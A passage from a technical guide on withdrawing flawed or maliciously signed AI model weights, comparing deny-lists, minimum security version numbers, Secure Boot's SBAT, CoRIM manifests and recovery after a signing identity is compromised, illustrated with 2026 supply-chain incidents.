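- **Minimum SVN.** Larkfield gives each release a security version number, as in SGX and Azure, and the clinic's policy requires at least 3.
- **Short-lived endorsements.** Larkfield signs each endorsement for a week at a time and stops renewing the one for version 2. Google's Oak project does this for programs, as Binder describes.
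- **List of current releases.** Larkfield signs a dated list of every release it supports and leaves version 2 out of the next edition.

The table assumes that the SVNs match the version numbers.

| Method | d1 | d2 | d3 and d4 | If the host withholds the news | If Larkfield goes offline for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-list without an expiry date | Accept | Reject | Accept | d2 stays acceptable indefinitely | Service continues |
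| Minimum SVN of 3 in the clinic's policy | Reject | Reject | Accept | d2 stays acceptable until the clinic raises the minimum | Service continues |
| Endorsements renewed weekly | Accept | Reject after expiry | Accept | d2's endorsement still expires | Service stops |
| Dated list of current releases | Accept | Reject | Accept | d2 stays acceptable until the old list expires | Service stops |

The last two columns show an unavoidable trade-off. An approval that stays valid for a month without messages from Larkfield also stays valid if the host blocks them for that month, because a verifier that depends on those messages can't distinguish the two cases. A deny-list with an expiry date has the same trade-off as the last two methods.

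If Larkfield signs a new list every day, an automated server probably needs access to the key, which makes the key easier to steal. TUF avoids this by having one role sign the list of approved files and another sign a list of the latest versions of those lists. A separate automated process regularly signs a short timestamped statement containing a digest of the second list. Only the timestamp key has to stay online. Someone who stole it could make old lists look current until their own expiry dates, but couldn't approve a new file.

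The clinic can also set an age limit without Larkfield's help. Intel's policy tool has such a rule for the processor's firmware and other platform components, rejecting them once their security level is more than a chosen number of months old. An age limit for models would eventually exclude version 2, but also every other old version.

### Why a minimum of 3 also bars version 1

Suppose Larkfield introduced the flaw in version 2. A relying party that spent months testing version 1 would want to keep it, but a minimum version of 3 would reject version 1 too.

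Choosing different numbers in release order doesn't help. Write s(v) for the SVN of version v and m for the minimum. To accept version 1 and reject version 2, the policy needs:

`s(1) ≥ m > s(2)`

But if the counter never falls from one release to the next, s(1) can't be greater than s(2), so a minimum that rejects one release also rejects every earlier one. This works well for a program whose developers find an old flaw and fix it for good, but less well for models, because new training can introduce a flaw that the previous version didn't have.

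Larkfield can get around this by signing a new endorsement that gives d1 an SVN of 3. The weights don't have to change because the SVN is in a separate signed statement. The number then no longer follows release order. It means that the model has none of the flaws that level 3 excludes. (If Larkfield had put the SVN in a `release.json` file in the model's folder, it would have to publish a new folder and manifest, although the weights would be the same.)

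A deny-list is simpler for blocking one bad version between two good ones. Setting a minimum version becomes more useful when many old versions share a flaw, as happened with PC boot loaders.

### Secure Boot and the limits of a deny-list

Most PCs use firmware that follows the UEFI standard, whose Secure Boot feature applies a signer rule with a deny-list to boot programs instead of model weights. The firmware runs a boot program only if a trusted authority, usually Microsoft, has approved it and it isn't on the deny-list, which is called `dbx`.

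In 2020, a flaw called BootHole affected GRUB, a boot loader that many Linux systems use. Many organisations had signed their own builds of GRUB, often in several versions, and every affected build had a different digest. According to shim's *SBAT.md*, the response added 3 certificates and 150 digests to the revocation list, `dbx`, on ordinary PCs, using 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, so two more events that size would have overflowed it. According to a comment in the source code of iPXE's *Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT)*, `dbx` can hold fewer than ten revocation events in total.

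Revoking certificates instead would also have blocked boot programs with no flaw, because a single Microsoft certificate generally covers a full year of boot programs from other companies.

Microsoft ran into the same limit with its own software. In a rollback attack, the BlackLotus malware replaced the repaired Windows boot manager with an older signed version that still had the flaw. Microsoft needed to block boot managers from more than ten years of Windows releases, too many for `dbx`. It listed only a few there by digest and blocked the rest with a separate policy file. The firmware stores the policy's version number, so an attacker can't replace the policy with an older one.

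#### Generation numbers

The developers of shim, a small program that Microsoft signs so that it can start Linux boot loaders, proposed a shorter form of revocation called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each signed program contains the names of its components and a generation number for each. When developers fix a serious flaw, they raise the number. The PC stores a minimum for each component, and shim refuses to load anything below it. One of the sample revocation lists in shim's specification is:

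```
sbat,1
shim,1
grub,2
grub.fedora,2
```

This list is 35 bytes long, however many GRUB builds it blocks. Blocking the next generation only requires changing a 2 to a 3.

#### What old checkers still let through

SBAT works only if the program that loads GRUB supports it, and shim has done so only since version 15.3. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 older copies of shim, all version 0.9 or earlier, that still had valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could copy one onto a fully updated PC, together with a flawed GRUB that it trusted, even if the PC's owner had never installed either program. The old shim would then load that GRUB without checking the minimum generation number.

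ESET reported the problem on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft added the 11 digests to `dbx` on 9 June, 113 days later. PCs that haven't installed the update remain exposed, even though the signing certificate expired on 27 June. ESET explains that Secure Boot ignores the expiry date and continues to trust programs signed under that certificate.

The same weakness could affect Heron if a loader inside the TEE enforces the minimum SVN. The host could start an older, validly signed loader that doesn't check the minimum. The clinic's policy for weights therefore works only if its policy for code rejects old loaders. If the clinic's own verifier enforces the minimum instead, the host can't substitute an older verifier.

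Raising a minimum also blocks the older versions of people who haven't updated. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that some vendors' updates in 2024 caused failures on PCs with two operating systems. Microsoft warned that its fix would stop existing Windows recovery and installation media from starting until users updated them. If Larkfield raised Heron's minimum without warning, every service still running version 1 would fail at its next appraisal.

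### Branches and fine-tuned copies

The 32 kB limit doesn't apply to a verifier on an ordinary server. Even 10,000 withdrawn digests would need only 320 kB at 32 bytes each. Finding all the digests is harder. If other people have quantized or fine-tuned version 2, their copies may have inherited the flaw, and Larkfield may not know those copies exist.

A single counter also works poorly for such a family. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Heron 3 and accidentally includes patients' names in the training data. Raising Heron's minimum version to 4 would block the hospital's model, but it would also block Larkfield's sound version 3.

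SBAT handles the equivalent case with two counters, one for the shared component and one for each organisation's variant. In one of shim's examples, a fictional Vendor C makes a mistake while adding a shared fix to its own GRUB. It raises only its own counter, from 1 to 2, and nobody else has to release anything. When a later flaw requires a higher shared minimum, Vendor C's entry can be removed from the revocation list. Vendor C keeps its counter at 2 in its programs because some PCs may still have the older list.

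The hospital's models could use the same arrangement:

| Model | Shared number, `heron` | Hospital's number, `heron.hospital` | Result with minimums of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's first fine-tuned model | 3 | 1 | Reject |
| Hospital's corrected model | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| Larkfield's Heron 3 | 3 | None | Accept |
| A fine-tuned copy of Heron 2 | 2 | None | Reject |

The clinic has to require the shared number on every derived model, because raising the minimum for `heron` wouldn't affect an endorsement that included only the hospital's own number.

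The clinic also has to trust the hospital to choose the shared number honestly. In SBAT, a vendor that uses a generation number must include all the fixes that number requires. Software developers can often add a fix to an old version, so a GRUB build based on version 1.96 can have the same generation number as one based on 2.05. Model weights can't be patched as simply, so the hospital would probably have to redo its fine-tuning on version 3, or test its copy of version 2 thoroughly enough to show that the flaw is gone.

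For a product that nobody maintains, shim's specification recommends setting the minimum above the highest number the product ever used. Larkfield could retire an abandoned medical branch this way without listing its releases. The same method works for test models that Larkfield signed with its production key.

### What CoRIM provides

CoRIM, the IETF draft format for reference values, has several tools for withdrawing a version. Under CoRIM, the verifier only adds claims after the first phase of appraisal, so a new manifest from Larkfield can't cancel a match with an old one. Either the verifier has to discard the old reference value in the first phase, or the clinic's policy has to reject the model at the end.

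#### Minimum SVN

CoRIM distinguishes an exact SVN from a minimum. The result of a comparison depends on which kind is in the condition and which is in the set of claims about the machine:

| Condition | Claim about the machine | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| SVN 3 | SVN 4 | No, because an exact SVN must be equal |
| Minimum 3 | SVN 4 | Yes |
| SVN 3 | Minimum 3 | No, because the draft forbids this comparison |
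| Minimum 3 | Minimum 4 | No, because two minimums must be equal |

Birkholz and colleagues let an endorser state the lowest acceptable SVN, and describe anything lower as unsafe for normal use. But if Larkfield adds "minimum 3" to the claims, the matching rules don't compare that minimum with the model's actual SVN, so the clinic's policy has to do it.

A minimum also doesn't work in Heron's reference value, because the server's evidence contains no SVN to compare it with. The clinic should therefore check the minimum in its final policy, and accept only an SVN recorded under Larkfield's key:

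```
require a reference-value claim for Heron's weights
        under Larkfield's key
require an SVN claim for Heron
        under Larkfield's key, with SVN >= 3
```

#### Validity periods

A manifest can include a validity period, and the verifier must discard it after the end date. Birkholz and colleagues define this period as the time when the signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status. Larkfield could therefore put each release in its own manifest, valid for a week, and stop renewing the manifest for version 2.

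The period is optional, however, and a manifest without one never expires. Larkfield could also revoke the manifest, but CoRIM has no standard tag type for revocation notices, so Larkfield and the clinic would have to agree on how to send one.

#### Replacement links

A tag inside a manifest can include a link that marks it as a replacement for another tag, and the verifier must then disregard the old tag's information. Birkholz and colleagues intend this for correcting errors. Larkfield could use it to cancel the reference value for d2.

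The new tag must contain at least one statement, like every tag of this type. A useful statement would be a conditional endorsement that marks any model with digest d2 as withdrawn. The clinic's policy could reject models with that mark, which would turn the endorsement into a deny-list entry. Like any deny-list entry, it has no effect if the verifier never receives it.

The rule for replacement links doesn't require the old and new tags to have the same signer. A verifier that followed it literally might let the server's developer cancel Larkfield's approval of version 3. The clinic should accept a replacement only from the original signer or somebody it has authorised for that purpose.

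A higher version number is a weaker signal. Under the draft, a corrected tag must have a higher number than the earlier tag, but the higher number alone doesn't mean the earlier tag must be discarded.

#### Tag lists

A Concise Tag List (CoTL) specifies which tags a verifier may use. If the clinic's policy requires such lists, the verifier ignores every tag that no valid list has activated. It seems Larkfield could easily withdraw version 2 by leaving its tag out of the next list.

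Leaving it out isn't enough. Under the draft's rules, the verifier processes all the lists that are valid at the time and activates every tag in any of them. Suppose Larkfield withdraws version 2 on 10 March:

```
list 7   valid 1 March to 31 March     heron/1  heron/2  heron/3
list 8   valid 10 March to 9 April     heron/1  heron/3  heron/4
```

On 15 March both lists are valid, so all four versions are active. Version 2 stays active until list 7 expires, about three weeks after Larkfield left it out.

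Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to discard some valid lists under its own policy. The clinic could therefore use only the highest-numbered list from Larkfield, which would deactivate version 2 as soon as list 8 arrived. The expiry date, which is required for a tag list but not for a manifest, would still matter if somebody withheld list 8.

Larkfield also shouldn't simply delete version 2's tag from its server. If any tag on a list is unavailable, the verifier has to reject the whole list. A newly installed verifier that had list 7 but couldn't find `heron/2` would reject versions 1 and 3 as well, until it received list 8.

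### How long can a withdrawn version stay in use?

The delay depends on how long each approval lasts and whether one approval can start the clock on another. Let:

- E be the lifetime of an endorsement or list of current releases
- C be the time for which the verifier reuses a stored answer
- T be the lifetime of the attestation result, often called a token

The worst case begins when Larkfield renews version 2's endorsement and withdraws the version a moment later. The host blocks the news. Just before the endorsement expires, the verifier checks it and stores the answer. Just before that stored answer expires, the verifier uses it to issue a token. The host can then present the token until:

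`delay = E + C + T`

As an example, take an endorsement lifetime of seven days, a cache time of one day and a token lifetime of one hour:

| Situation | Longest delay | With the example values |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier reuses its stored answer after the endorsement expires | E + C + T | 8 days 1 hour |
| The verifier checks the endorsement's expiry date every time | E + T | 7 days 1 hour |
| The token also expires no later than the endorsement | E | 7 days |
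| Nobody blocks the news, and the verifier downloads a deny-list once a day | C + T | 1 day 1 hour |

The first three rows assume a successful freeze. Shortening the token's lifetime to five minutes would hardly change their delays, since almost all of the delay comes from the endorsement. In the last row, the cache adds the most delay, and downloading the deny-list every hour would cut the total to two hours.

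These figures start when Larkfield publishes the withdrawal, so they leave out the time it takes to discover the flaw. They also hold only if the clinic stops using a connection when its token expires. If the clinic checks the token only when opening a connection, and keeps connections open for up to 12 hours, the delay can be up to 12 hours longer.

Larkfield can shorten E, but it then has less time to recover from a failure. If it renews seven-day endorsements daily, the newest one is at most a day old when an outage starts at Larkfield, so the service can keep running through an outage of up to six days. With two-day endorsements, it might keep running for only one day. The right value of E depends on whether a week of answers from a flawed model would do more harm than an interruption at all 40 relying parties.

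### Keys that a service already has

Withdrawing a version affects only future decisions. If the clinic has already released a decryption key to a server running version 2, rejecting the server at its next appraisal doesn't remove the key from the server's protected memory. The server can keep decrypting any patient records that the host supplies. The clinic can't delete the key itself, because the TEE that prevents the host from reading the key also prevents the clinic from accessing it.

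The clinic can limit the damage by encrypting new records with a new key and releasing that key only to servers that pass the updated policy. It can also re-encrypt the existing records, but the old server can still read any old encrypted copies the host has kept. Short-lived keys reduce this problem in advance. If the clinic uses a different key for each day's records, a server that loses approval on Tuesday can't read Wednesday's.

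The server's code could instead delete each key after an hour unless the clinic renews its permission. The clinic would have to check that the measured code does this, and that it doesn't rely on a clock that the host can stop.

Larkfield has a similar problem if it distributes Heron's weights in encrypted form. It can prevent new servers from loading version 2 by refusing to release the key, even when relying parties haven't updated their policies. But a server that has already decrypted version 2 can keep running it. If the server's code saved the key on disk in a form that only the same TEE can open, the server might also restart without asking Larkfield for the key again.

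## What happens when an approved signer is compromised?

Larkfield can withdraw a flawed version of Heron because it still controls its signing identity. The thief who signed the malicious weights, d5, can also sign other models, or even a false notice withdrawing version 3. What else the thief can do, and who can stop the thief, depends on what the thief has taken over.

### Four ways to sign as Larkfield

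| What the attacker controls | What the clinic would accept | What could reveal it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a long-lived key | Anything the attacker signs, from any computer | A log entry that matches no Larkfield release | Every relying party removes the key |
| A Larkfield account | Anything the attacker signs while able to log in | The same, plus an unfamiliar login | Larkfield recovers the account, and relying parties reject what the attacker signed |
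| The signing workflow | Anything the workflow signs, under its correct name | The same, plus an odd workflow run | Larkfield repairs the workflow, and relying parties reject what the attacker signed |
| The identity provider or certificate authority | Signatures under any identity it covers, including other publishers' | A certificate that the named owner never requested | The provider or authority replaces its keys, and verifiers update theirs |

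An attacker who has copied a signing key can keep using it after Larkfield has secured its own systems. If a thief hijacks an account, Larkfield can stop new signatures by resetting the password and ending the thief's sessions, without changing any policy. If an attacker subverts a workflow, Larkfield can turn it off, but must find out how the attacker's code got in before using it again. If somebody takes over the identity provider or Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, Larkfield can only warn people, and the clinic has to question every signer that relied on the same service.

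Larkfield can narrow down the cause by comparing the log entry for d5 with other records. Suppose the certificate in the entry names Larkfield's workflow. If GitHub recorded a run at that time, the attacker probably got into the workflow. If it didn't, the identity provider or Fulcio may have issued credentials for a run that never happened.

### Malicious releases with valid signatures

Attackers released malicious software through genuine publishers' workflows several times in 2026. They targeted code packages rather than model weights, but the workflows authenticated with the same kind of GitHub token that could be used to sign Heron.

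TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript libraries on npm, the main JavaScript package index. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. According to Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026), the attackers hadn't stolen any npm credentials or tricked a maintainer, and the whole TanStack team used two-factor login.

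The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's release workflow, where it stole the workflow's OIDC token. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) examines which checks could have caught this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for showing how a publisher built its software. Each malicious package had a valid signature and an accurate provenance record, which names the repository, workflow and branch that produced the package. The packages would therefore have passed both a check for the expected builder and the clinic's exact workflow rule.

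Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* reports that an outside researcher caught the attack within 20 minutes. The researcher, Kurmi (2026), credits an automated tool that analyses packages. The malware still spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of Mistral, an AI company. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes an outside investigation that began on 1 June, three weeks later, and found no evidence of tampering in the code that the company delivers to users.

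Kurmi wrote that the packages had valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. According to SLSA, the provenance was valid but the build platform didn't meet Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which ties a package to its source repository and a hosted build system. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with another's cached files or reach the platform's signing secrets. SLSA says this isolation would have prevented the attack, so Larkfield should check that the platform running its signing workflow provides it.

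The TanStack attack left one clear warning sign, which was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". A test had caught a problem, but only after the packages were out. Standard provenance checks ignore a run's status. The SLSA project thinks an alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

In a second case, on 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account to release malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker added code to several repositories without any review and then started those repositories' workflows, so the provenance was valid again. SLSA has separate requirements for source code, which include recording whether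 a change went through the required review. A policy requiring those records as well might have rejected the packages. In July, attackers used the release workflows of another project, AsyncAPI, to publish four malicious packages with valid provenance, according to White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* (2026).

Altered model weights would probably take longer to find than TanStack's malware. A tool can search a package for code that steals passwords, but CoSAI warns that failures in compromised AI systems are often subtle and may show up only across many interactions. Larkfield might find the log entry for d5 quickly if it monitors the log, but otherwise the clinic could use the malicious weights for months.

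### Why revoking the certificate doesn't help

A certificate authority normally responds to a stolen key by publishing a notice that revokes the key's certificate, and verifiers then stop trusting the certificate. Revocation is useful when the certificate would otherwise last for years.

A Fulcio certificate lasts ten minutes. Even the quick discovery at TanStack took about twice that long, so the first certificates would have expired before anybody could revoke them. The signatures remain valid after that, because a certificate only has to be valid at the time of signing, as the one for d5 was. Sigstore designed Fulcio to avoid revocation, reasoning that a stolen key is of little use once its certificate has expired. But a thief who can log in as Larkfield doesn't need an old key, because they can request a new certificate for every malicious model.

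Larkfield also uses a new certificate for each release. Revoking d5's certificate would therefore achieve no more than adding d5 to the withdrawal list. The clinic has to change its policy's rule for the identity to shut out the thief's other models.

No common standard specifies how to do this. In the SCITT standard for transparency logs, Birkholz and colleagues tell signers to announce a compromised key clearly, but leave revocation strategies out of scope. They also advise a signer who learns that an artifact's quality has changed to log a new statement under the same issuer and subject names. That works for the flawed version 2 but not for d5, because the thief can also log statements under those names and contradict Larkfield's. Larkfield should sign its revocation notices with a separate key that it keeps offline.

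### Shutting out d5 and keeping the good versions

Suppose Larkfield logged the last of its own endorsements, for version 4, on 2 March. The thief took over its signing account on 14 April and logged an endorsement of d5 on 20 April, which Larkfield noticed on 22 April. The clinic can now drop the identity, keep it with a cut-off date, or pin the good digests while Larkfield moves to a new identity.

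| Response | d1, d3 and d4 | d5 | Larkfield's next release | What the clinic must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the identity | Reject | Reject | Reject | Nothing else |
| Accept only signatures logged before 14 April | Accept | Reject | Reject | The date of the breach and the log's times |
| Pin the good digests and add a new identity | Accept | Reject | Accept | The list of digests and the new identity |

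These changes take full effect only after earlier attestation results expire, and a server that already received decryption keys may still hold them.

#### Dropping the identity

Dropping the identity blocks d5 and any other model the thief has signed, including ones nobody has found yet. But it also blocks d1, d3 and d4, so the clinic loses Heron until Larkfield signs the good versions again. This is reasonable for the first few hours, when Larkfield may not know what else the thief did.

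#### Setting a cut-off

The clinic can instead keep the old identity and add a condition:

`accept only if the log recorded the signature before T`

Let b be the moment the thief first became able to sign, which is 14 April here. The cut-off T is safe only if it is no later than b. With a cut-off of 22 April, the date of discovery, the clinic would still accept d5. With a cut-off of 1 March, it would reject d5 but also lose d4.

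Larkfield may not know b. Its investigators might first date the breach to 20 April, when the entry for d5 appeared, and learn a month later that it began on 14 April. Any other malicious model that the thief logged between those two dates would pass a cut-off of 20 April. Larkfield should therefore compare every log entry before the cut-off with its own list of releases. An entry that isn't on the list suggests that the breach began before the cut-off.

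The condition must use the log's time rather than a date the signer supplies, because the thief can write any date into a signed manifest. It would reject a genuine endorsement that Larkfield signed in March but logged in late April. That rejection is harmless because Larkfield can sign again.

An attacker who controlled the log's clock could backdate d5. Sigstore says the operator of Rekor, its log, could fake a time much more easily within a short window than over a long one. Moving the cut-off back to 7 April would allow for some error in both the log's times and the estimated date of the breach. The clinic would not reject any genuine endorsements as a result, because Larkfield logged none between 7 and 14 April.

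The clinic can avoid relying on the log's clock if an independent witness saved a signed tree head before the breach. Suppose the witness knows it saved a tree head with 5 million entries on 7 April. The clinic can then require an inclusion proof for that tree head's root. d5 can't have such a proof, because adding it to the first 5 million entries would change the root.

If the thief stole the log's own signing key, receipts would no longer prove anything by themselves. Birkholz and colleagues say the operator can roll the log back to a point before the compromise, set up a new key and issue fresh receipts. The clinic would have to stop trusting the old log key, and Larkfield would have to re-register any endorsements logged after the rollback point.

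A cut-off rejects all future releases as well as d5. If the thief used only an account or a workflow, and never had a lasting key, the clinic could instead reject only signatures made from 14 April through 29 April, the day Larkfield finished its repairs. This works only if Larkfield has completely removed the thief's access. It can't work for a copied key, because Larkfield can't take the copy back.

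Under any cut-off, the clinic still needs d2 on its withdrawal list, since Larkfield logged that endorsement long before the breach.

#### Re-signing under a new identity

In the third response, the clinic removes the old identity, pins d1, d3 and d4, and adds a new Larkfield identity. Heron stays in service, and the clinic doesn't need to know the date of the breach.

The pinned list has to come from a source that the thief couldn't change, such as the clinic's own appraisal records from before April or an offline copy of Larkfield's release records. If Larkfield copied the digests from its signing system on 22 April, the list might include d5. The same mistake would be worse during re-signing, because Larkfield would then approve d5 under its new identity.

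Larkfield signs d1, d3 and d4 again under the new identity. The weights and their digests stay the same, so servers don't have to restart if the clinic's verifier does the checking. The clinic can then remove the pins. With 40 relying parties, this takes 40 policy edits immediately and another 40 later, compared with the 480 a year they would need if they always pinned digests.

The thief could also try to announce a new identity for Larkfield, so the clinic can't accept an announcement just because Larkfield's old identity signed it. Larkfield should give its relying parties the public half of a recovery key in advance, keep the private half offline, and use it only to sign announcements of a new identity.

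Okafor and colleagues build a similar protection into DiVerify, their system for checking the conditions under which somebody signed. Changing the trusted signers requires signatures from both the ordinary policy key and a more powerful root key. Policies also expire, and each verifier records the newest version it has accepted, so an attacker can't bring back an old policy that still lists the compromised signer as trusted.

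### Narrower identities

The narrower a compromised identity is, the fewer models the clinic loses by dropping it. If Larkfield used one identity for all its models, dropping it would mean rejecting every model the company had ever released. With a separate identity for Heron, the clinic would lose only Heron. Birkholz and colleagues require signers in SCITT to use each key for only one purpose and to replace keys regularly.

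Larkfield could go further and use a new identity each quarter. With 12 releases a year, dropping one identity would reject only three releases. But each of the 40 relying parties would have to add a new identity four times a year, for a total of 160 edits.

A narrow identity also leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking, because the exact workflow rule excludes employees who can change only other Larkfield repositories. In the Red Hat case, one employee's account was enough to add code to several repositories.

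Approving only the narrowest possible identity doesn't help when the attacker's code runs inside the approved workflow, as it did at TanStack. It also doesn't help if an identity provider or certificate authority issues false credentials, because the attacker can then get credentials for the identity that the policy names.

### Several checks at signing time

DiVerify requires evidence from several sources before it accepts a signature. Suppose a Larkfield employee uses it to sign version 4:

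1. The signing program starts a session with a new random number.
2. GitHub vouches for the employee's login. Depending on the policy, the program also collects proof that the employee has a certain hardware security key, and a fingerprint of the computer.
3. The program ties these claims to the session's random number, so that an attacker can't combine a login from one session with a hardware proof from another.
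4. The program creates a temporary key and signs the model. In the stronger modes it runs inside a TEE, which attests to the program's code and the temporary key.
5. The verifier checks that all the claims concern the same person and session, and that they satisfy its policy.

Okafor and colleagues define three levels of evidence. Level 1 needs only the login, so an attacker with a stolen password can still produce an acceptable signature. Level 2 adds the hardware key, and level 3 adds the computer. From level 2 upwards, an attacker who controls only GitHub's login service can't produce an acceptable signature. The sources have to be independent, so two accounts that the employee can recover through the same email address count as one.

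DiVerify also has three modes, which differ in who checks the signing program. The researchers measured their prototype on one Intel server, with ten runs for each combination of mode and level. The ranges cover the three levels:

| Mode | Who checks the signing program | Signing | Verification | Stored proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy-compatible | Nobody | 42–71 ms | 45–190 ms | 11.2–16.1 KB |
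| Trusted authentication | The certificate authority | 374–392 ms | 80–220 ms | 34.9–39.7 KB |
| Core | The verifier | 143–149 ms | 218–353 ms | 7.1–8.4 KB |

This added time hardly matters for a large model, because hashing its weights takes far longer. Larkfield would have more trouble changing its setup, because the two stronger modes need a TEE for the signing program, and trusted authentication also needs a modified version of Fulcio.

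The legacy-compatible mode works with ordinary Sigstore signing but gives weaker protection than its level suggests. Okafor and colleagues acknowledge that an altered signing program could fake claims in this mode. Someone with a stolen password could presumably run such a program, so the clinic shouldn't rely on a claim about the hardware key or computer unless something other than the signing program has authenticated it.

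The prototype's core mode doesn't need a certificate authority, so a compromised Fulcio wouldn't help the attacker. It also doesn't rely on Sigstore's log, so Larkfield would have to log its signatures separately before the clinic could apply a cut-off after a breach.

A subverted workflow is the hardest case for DiVerify. The part of the program inside the TEE signs the files it receives from an ordinary program outside. If the attacker's code passes it d5, the evidence will correctly show that an unaltered signing program signed d5. Nobody is present to notice in an automated workflow, and if a hardware key stays plugged in, the attacker's code can use it as easily as Larkfield's can. Okafor and colleagues suggest adding build provenance to the required evidence, but the malicious TanStack packages had accurate provenance.

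### Requiring a second signer

A second signer who checks the model independently can stop a subverted workflow. If the clinic also required an outside laboratory's signature, the thief would have to compromise the laboratory too, or persuade it to approve d5. A laboratory that automatically signs every model that already has a valid Larkfield signature adds no protection here.

For code, the second signer can be a rebuilder, an independent party that builds the program from the same source on its own machines. SLSA notes that if the build is reproducible, a tampered program would differ from the rebuilder's copy. Nobody is likely to repeat weeks of training to check Heron's weights, but a rebuilder could check a quantized copy if its maker has published the full recipe.

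Larkfield could also provide a second signature itself. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. If the clinic required both signatures, an attacker in the publishing workflow would lack the training system's signature for any weights swapped in after training. Requiring both would not protect against an attacker who had already altered the weights on the training machines.

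CoRIM lets several parties sign one manifest. Larkfield, as its creator, has to sign, and the laboratory can add a signature over the same content. Birkholz and colleagues require the verifier to check only the creator's signature unless its appraisal policy asks for more. The clinic therefore has to ask explicitly:

```
require a reference-value claim for Heron's weights
        with both authorities:
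          Larkfield's key
          the laboratory's key
```

The verifier should record the laboratory as an authority only after checking its signature. Otherwise the thief could satisfy this rule by attaching an invalid signature under the laboratory's name. The verifier should also count distinct signers rather than signatures, because the same format lets one party sign twice with different algorithms, and the thief could make both signatures with Larkfield's stolen identity.

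Two signers also give less protection if they depend on the same service. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of compromising each signer in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If both organisations sign through the same identity provider, and it has a 0.5% chance of compromise that year, the chance that both signers are compromised rises to about 0.54%. Larkfield could use keyless signing while the laboratory uses a hardware key, so that no single login service could approve d5 for both.

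Requiring a second signer can also delay updates. If the laboratory loses its key or closes for a month, the clinic can't accept a new version of Heron, even one that fixes a serious flaw. The clinic could instead name two laboratories and require signatures from Larkfield and either one of them. This would make updates more reliable but somewhat less secure, because an attacker who had compromised Larkfield could then target either laboratory.
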